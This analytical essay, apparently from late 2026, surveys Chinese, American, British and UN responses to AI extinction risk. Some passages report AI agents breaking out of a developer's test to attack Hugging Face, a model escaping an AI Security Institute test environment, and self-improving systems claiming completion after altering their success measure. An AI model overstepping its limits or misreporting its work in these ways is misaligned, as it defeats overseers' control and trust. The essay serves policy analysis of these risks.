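Two months later, TC260 repeated Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word in its framework, and Party writers have also used it, which is a good sign that it is official policy. The sentence commits the government to a goal, but it doesn't specify how to tell that people are losing control or what should happen to a company whose model escapes.

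Xi praised openness in the same speech, which is hard to reconcile with control. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safety features of such models and that developers can't then fix every copy. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, which suggests the regulators saw some danger in unlimited access.

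The government has gone into more detail on AI agents. In May, the internet regulator and other departments issued guidelines on them. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026) lists these in English as opinions on the "Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents", a title that gives innovation as much weight as standardization. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

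For an agent that books train tickets, this could mean asking its user before it pays. It is much harder to see how a person could keep the final say over a group of agents as large as the one behind the July attack. Those agents also had no user, because they were taking a developer's test. The duty to discover and block bad behaviour fits the attack better, but OpenAI was already trying to do that and was still slow to notice it.

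China hasn't proposed anything like Amodei's embedded evaluators. According to the Straits Times, its standards let developers commission safety assessments from outsiders and describe a role for outside researchers in auditing open models. An assessor the developer chooses and pays is a weak check on that developer. Outside audits of open models could be more useful, since anyone with enough computing power can run the models and publish the results.

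### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally. In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that major risks to human survival might even emerge.

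This nearly summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, though it is far less confident. Qing presents only the signs of escape as fact, treats the new goals and the threat to survival as possibilities, and doesn't explain how the goals would lead to the threat.

In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates the Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean "intelligence burst". Unlike an explosion in Good's sense, a burst could be any period of very rapid progress, including the one since 2023.

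The rest of the essay somewhat supports the stronger translation, because Qing has already described advanced agents that keep evolving on their own. But the translations differ only on how AI would become dangerous, and both contain the same warning about human survival.

Qing's warning about a threat to survival is harder to judge because it is one sentence in a long essay about other problems. Qing lists four challenges: technology that keeps changing, risks that cross borders, unequal development and conflicting values. The warning comes at the end of the passage on cross-border risks, after fake recordings of politicians, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing calls the threat to survival more alarming than these, but then turns to inequality and doesn't mention the threat again.

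On inequality, Qing cites the World Bank for the claim that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing spends the middle of the essay on the failings of international governance: agreements take years, the many forums don't coordinate, nobody enforces the rules, and rivalry destroys trust. Qing blames unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

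Qing's remedies mostly match these complaints. Qing says countries should share tools for detecting risks and fake content, and help poorer countries with computing power and training. Each government should choose its own form of regulation, leave industry room to experiment, and set red lines. Qing doesn't specify the red lines or propose slowing AI development, inspecting data centres or setting a capability threshold.

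Qing's advice on where to begin is hard to reconcile with the warning about survival. Qing wants countries to start with uncontroversial subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, and move to harder ones as trust grows. But Qing also complains that a single technical standard can take years to negotiate while AI changes constantly. If an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, governments can't safely leave that subject until last.

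Qing's defence is that rival blocs can't reach a full agreement soon, so they should do what they can. That may be realistic, and shared disease monitoring would help against one of the routes to extinction that RAND studied. But rivals who barely trust each other can still agree to limit their most dangerous weapons, as START I showed.

### A policy signal or the journal's own view

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. In the same post, jacquesthibs says the sentence may reflect the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

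There are several reasons to treat the sentence as a signal. The Party controls the journal, so its editors are unlikely to have printed it by accident. Official texts had already used similar words. TC260 mentioned human survival in September, and the Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website used the same idea to explain the 2025 framework. The essay also came out three days before Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen.

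However, the journal gives no title or office for Qing Yuan. The essay quotes Xi twice, but neither quotation mentions survival. It also repeats Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word. The passage on an intelligence explosion is not part of that official wording and leads to no new policy.

The sentence is therefore better evidence of what people can now say in the Party's leading journal than of what the government will do. Chinese officials who want stricter rules can still cite the Party's own journal instead of a foreign company, and American negotiators can point to the text. It would be a stronger signal if Xi used such language himself, or if a regulator held back a Chinese model on those grounds.

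### Disagreement in the Party and state press

Other articles on *Qiushi*'s website show that the Party press has no single view. In June the site carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), from the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*. Yang argues that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own, not a form of digital life or a black box that can do anything. Yang also says that panic about machines replacing people could lead to bad strategic decisions.

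Six weeks later the same website published nearly the opposite. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026) asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong compares the agents that attacked Hugging Face to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong uses Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips to explain that a system can be dangerous without malice. Even if every sentence it writes is harmless, hundreds or thousands of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined.

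Zhong's point answers much of Yang's argument, since a tool without consciousness could still pursue a goal in harmful ways. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10% to 20% chance that people completely lose control of AI. The article also includes the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider the danger real.

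Zhong less convincingly blames the attack on America's reliance on the market and lack of attention to safety, and claims that the European Union's strict rules hold back innovation. But in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, the Straits Times reports. If Chinese and American models both do this, the cause is probably how developers everywhere train their models.

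State newspapers have been more hostile to American proposals than to the idea that AI is dangerous. On 10 September *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper, reported on three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report was fairly neutral and pointed out that the researchers weren't describing an immediate threat (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). But the *Straits Times* reports that *Global Times* also attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

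Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust a slowdown proposed by the leading company, especially when its chief executive also wants to restrict China's access to chips. American critics such as Karpf have raised much the same suspicion about Anthropic's motives.

*People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, discussed superintelligence in January, well before the American warnings. Its commentator Peng Fei contrasts people's enthusiasm for AGI with their attitude to superintelligence in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). His guest, Zeng Yi, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and believes that AI could cause human extinction.

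Commercial media have sometimes gone further. In Bingchuan Sixiangku's *三大AI巨头齐呼刹车，令人不安的事情才刚刚开始* (2026), Zhou Longbin comments on Jacob Coxon's warning after leaving Anthropic and on three American company leaders' support for a slowdown. Zhou writes that AI companies are giving their models more intelligence and more access than they can control. Zhou also quotes a passage from the Chinese science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* in which arrogance is a bigger obstacle to survival than weakness or ignorance, and suggests that people who believe they can control AI forever may be guilty of that arrogance.

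### The security minister's more immediate fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence agency, published an essay in a government outlet on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports his concern that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical computer systems. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) adds that he considers AI an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and to political stability.

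Neither of these dangers requires an AI system with goals of its own. A foreign government could use an obedient model to attack a power grid, and the Party's opponents could use one to spread their ideas. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. She says China has rejected the American warnings as "fearmongering". In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), Puel considers China's part in the AI race inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

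"Control" can therefore mean people's control over AI or the Party's control over people. Some measures serve both purposes, such as making companies test their models and report incidents. But testing whether a model gives forbidden political answers doesn't show whether it would copy itself to another server. A model could pass every political test and still have the faults that led to the July attack.

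The Party's interest in its own survival could still lead it to guard against this risk. An AI system that escaped all human control would also escape the Party's, so even leaders who care only about staying in power have a reason to prevent it.

Chen's fears could also make a slowdown less likely. If American models threaten Chinese infrastructure, one obvious response is to build equally capable Chinese models to defend it. Hugging Face's experience supports this. It investigated the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

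### Scientists and company leaders

Chinese scientists disagree about extinction, as American ones do. On 4 July, less than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and cause their extinction. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also quotes him as saying people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. He heads a safety institute, so his opinion isn't a good guide to what Chinese researchers generally think.

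Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University, is more sceptical. In an interview for the news site The Paper, *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (Zhang, 2026), Ma describes AI as essentially a tool and calls talk of an "AI doomsday" exaggerated. But Ma takes the concerns behind such talk seriously and wants safety to advance as fast as capability. An agent that got out of control could do real harm, for instance through cyberattacks.

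Some of Ma's caution comes from experiments on self-improving AI. Systems sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had instead changed the measure of success. As the code grows more complex and the reports longer, researchers can no longer check everything themselves. They have to ask the AI what it did, without knowing whether they can trust the answer.

Ma says that safety researchers mostly deal with 9,999 cases out of 10,000, but the rare remaining one can be very serious. Testing for such failures is slow because researchers would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 (0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both, though recent models often don't. Ma concedes that looking for such rare cases may not be profitable,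 which is a good argument for public funding or legal requirements.

Other Chinese researchers and companies are trying to achieve the recursive self-improvement that Ma's team is trying to make safe. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese developers wanted to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out a path to AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The title echoes Good's remark about the last invention that people need ever make, but these researchers treat that invention as a goal.

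Company leaders are just as open about it. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), sees recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI. He says it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Tang's position resembles that of the American executives who warn about this technology while developing it.

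jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, they expect AI to match people but don't take seriously the prospect of artificial superintelligence, or ASI. That would explain a lot. A company that expects AI to stop near human level has good reason to worry about faulty agents and cyberattacks, but much less reason to worry about extinction. This is one blogger's impression, though, and jacquesthibs thinks opinion could change quickly.

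Chinese companies' plans are also a practical test of Xi's promise that people will stay in control. TC260 warned about self-improving AI four days before CNA reported on the five-stage plan, and companies had helped write the committee's framework, so both regulators and developers know about the danger. But the committee asks for vigilance, which companies can exercise without slowing down.

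## How the United States, Britain and the United Nations treat the risk

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a week, the US president, members of Congress and British politicians were arguing about whether AI could kill everyone. By the end of November, the American, British and French governments and the head of the United Nations had each set out a position on AI's dangers, but none came with a new binding limit on how capable AI may become.

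### The resignation and the estimates that followed

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to continue.

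He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told the news site Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers fear than of wrongdoing by Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

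Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. His statement about the plan is probably more informative than his estimate, since many serious researchers would put the risk far lower, but he is in a good position to know whether his employer has a plan.

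Two more safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. On 14 September a former Google DeepMind employee also warned that AI could "kill all humans", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026).

People more senior than Coxon had said much the same before and attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, suggests that people may have been more willing to listen because of the attack on Hugging Face,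 or because AI had become so much smarter. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres helped too.

Lichtenberg also warns that a belief can spread just because people copy each other. Suppose each person's private judgment of a warning is right two-thirds of the time. If the first two people endorse the warning, a third who privately doubts it has reason to go along, because two judgments outweigh one. The same applies to everyone after that, so a million endorsements could reflect the judgment of only two people. If the warning were false, those two would both endorse it one time in nine. This is a good reason to ignore the number of views. The argument applies less to Hubinger, who had his own evidence, although researchers at one company may share blind spots.

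Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. Politicians soon had suggestions, including doing very little.

### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

| Date in 2026 | What President Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" |
| 14 September | Called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" |
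| 22 September | Rejected global control of AI at the United Nations |
| 4 October | Created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force |
| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 19 November | Said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

Trump's position changed less than these statements suggest. He had mentioned guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he gave no details and said the warnings were about "things that won't happen". He also kept the same main reason for resisting strict rules, that the United States must beat China. In Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he says he doesn't want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claims has no such restrictions. China's guidelines on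 AI agents show that this claim is wrong.

Trump also argued on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. CP24's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) quotes him saying that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He had some basis for this, as The Next Web reports that the White House used national security powers in June to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

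The US government can stop a model without a new law. But if officials decide case by case, companies can't know in advance what standard they must meet. A president also can't act on a danger that nobody has noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the July attack. Trump's term ends in January 2029, years before the end of the period Hubinger's estimate covers, which runs to 2036.

Trump's allies say the alarm is manufactured. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated operation tied to the election season. Campaigners may well have amplified the warnings, but they didn't invent the worry, since thousands of AI researchers had already given AI Impacts similar estimates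 in 2023.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump announced that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence" in its documents, saying that "artificial" made it sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The new name is confusing because a promise to lead the world in "super intelligence" could mean either better chatbots or the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares think would kill everyone. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

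The task force has the same name and a similar aim. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America stays ahead, and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton leads it, and its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The commission enforces competition law, so having its head on the task force could help if companies want permission to slow down together. But Trump's announcement didn't mention extinction or give the task force any power over companies.

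Trump had called the danger a hoax, but on 19 November Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) that he had acknowledged to foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. His policy changed much less, because he still opposed the kind of rules that could force a company to stop.

### Congress

Two senators went further in their statements. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, cited the danger to humanity and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Smith reports that the bill would include 20-year prison sentences for people who work on superintelligence.

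The leaders of the House of Representatives were more cautious. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with the industry, but said that people didn't need to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat, wanted "decisive action" to slow development down. AsiaOne noted that neither offered concrete steps, and that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years. Amodei's pacing plan gave them something more specific to debate, but meanwhile most of the binding rules on American companies came from the states and the European Union.

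### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn. After the first, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two governments described the second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's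 *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had used nearly the same words in July.

These accounts are compatible, but they describe different commitments. Bessent's version is the most specific, and it would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would apply to the two countries' armed forces but not to AI companies. It also wouldn't remove the danger, which RAND took seriously, that an AI system might deceive the people who decide whether to launch.

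Smith argues that a slowdown requires China to be "properly scared" of AI. Fear makes racing less attractive, but it may not be enough to stop it. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, a joint slowdown at 60, losing at 20 and extinction at 0. If one side slows down, the other gets 100 × (1 − *p*) on average by racing, where *p* is the chance that racing kills everyone. That is more than the 60 from a joint slowdown unless *p* is at least 40%.

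With a 10% risk like Hubinger's, each side would be tempted to race even if the other held back. At 50%, both would prefer to slow down together, but each would still race if it expected the other to, because slowing down alone would mean losing without making anyone safer. The numbers are only illustrative, and a government that cared more about survival would stop racing at a much lower risk. In either case, each side would need some way to check on the other, which an incident channel doesn't provide.

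### The Paris Call

Other governments have tried to reach agreements that include more countries. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories' main promises are outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

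Both would help against a dangerous model, but neither is specific to extinction. The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the words "where appropriate" allow a company to decide that testing is not appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic already have stronger duties under the EU's AI Act.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Call, so a warning from OpenAI might never reach Google DeepMind through it, even if both companies were training their models in the same risky way. The Call could still be a start, because a country can join a voluntary scheme without changing its laws. It would do more if the companies that signed also agreed on which incidents they must report and how quickly.

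### Guterres's call for a global framework

United Nations officials had been pressing for action since September, when the human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to adopt "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Türk's appeal alongside Coxon's warning.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight to support it. His request covered AI risks in general, and countries would have to decide which companies or projects to restrain.

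Independent oversight would be a big step, since the United Nations now has only a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, neither of which can stop anyone. But Guterres can't impose a framework, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the negotiating. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on this subject. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. Two months earlier, at UN headquarters, Trump had rejected global control of AI.

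### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

A week after Guterres, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the extinction argument in his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

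Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Extinction isn't one of the four subjects, though better oversight and independent checks might make it less likely.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, because it includes both the United States and China. Burnham's main principle should be easy for China to accept, since it is almost the same as Xi's. Agreeing on what it requires will be harder. A company could say that humans control its models because an engineer can switch them off, while an inspector might want proof that the engineer would notice a problem in time. G20 agreements need every member's consent and aren't legally binding, so the compact would depend on each government to pass its own laws.

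Burnham has indicated that Britain will wait for international principles before it passes its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. Waiting avoids rules that might soon clash with an international agreement, but California passed its law without waiting for one, and a British law on testing would give negotiators a working example. Some British politicians want to go further. Lichtenberg mentions a former Treasury minister who called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP who proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

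| Initiative | Main concern | Who would have to change | What is binding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | AI incidents, military decisions and human control | The two governments | Nothing that limits AI development |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents | Companies that signed | Nothing |
| Guterres's framework | AI risks in general | Not yet decided | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control | G20 governments, and companies through their laws | Nothing |

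### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think governments are listening to the wrong warnings. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that AI was already doing harm. They pointed to exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few companies. They argued that talk of imaginary powerful "digital minds" distracts from the companies responsible for these harms.

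Huamani notes that sceptics have also seen the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, a suspicion that Anthropic's planned share sale had already strengthened. This theory doesn't fit Coxon well, since he said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though his OpenAI shares might still benefit.

On 14 September, Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could bankrupt them, and he meant the question as a reason for suspicion. But if the rules would bankrupt them, they can't be calling for them as a way to make money. The suspicion makes more sense for rules that only large companies can afford.

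Sacks and Gebru both distrust the alarm about extinction. Sacks opposes heavy regulation, but Gebru and her co-authors want governments to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what their products do.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested, at least in part, the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, people remained more concerned about the present harms.

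This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for everything else. It doesn't show that governments can take on extinction risk without neglecting other problems, because parliaments have limited time to debate bills and regulators have limited numbers of inspectors. A few headlines in an experiment are also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage, and nobody has run a similar test on lawmakers' time or budgets.

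In practice the two concerns have often reinforced each other. Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI by combining plans for safety, child protection and job losses. Some policies also serve both concerns. A duty to report incidents, for example, applies equally to a chatbot that harms a teenager and an agent that escapes from a test. The conflict is sharper over policies aimed only at superintelligence. A limit on training compute would do little for someone rejected by a faulty hiring program.

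### What the public thinks

Polls show widespread worry about AI, but the answers depend a lot on the question. In May 2023, 61% of the 4,415 American adults polled by Reuters and Ipsos agreed that AI posed risks to humanity. In the September 2026 poll reported by the Express Tribune, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The percentages are similar, but "risks to humanity" could include mass unemployment, so comparing them doesn't show whether fear of extinction has grown.

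In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was safe. The sampling margin of error was only about two percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem, because few people would say they want something developed before it is safe. A question that mentioned possible cures for diseases, or the chance that China would develop it first, might have produced a very different result.

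The strongest opposition is to data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% said it isn't "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Politicians have responded to this opposition much faster than to warnings about extinction. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction.

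Blocking data centres could slow AI development somewhat, whatever the reason for doing it. But someone who objects to a data centre because it is noisy and raises their electricity bill may be satisfied if the company moves it to another state and pays for its own power, though neither change would make the AI models safer.
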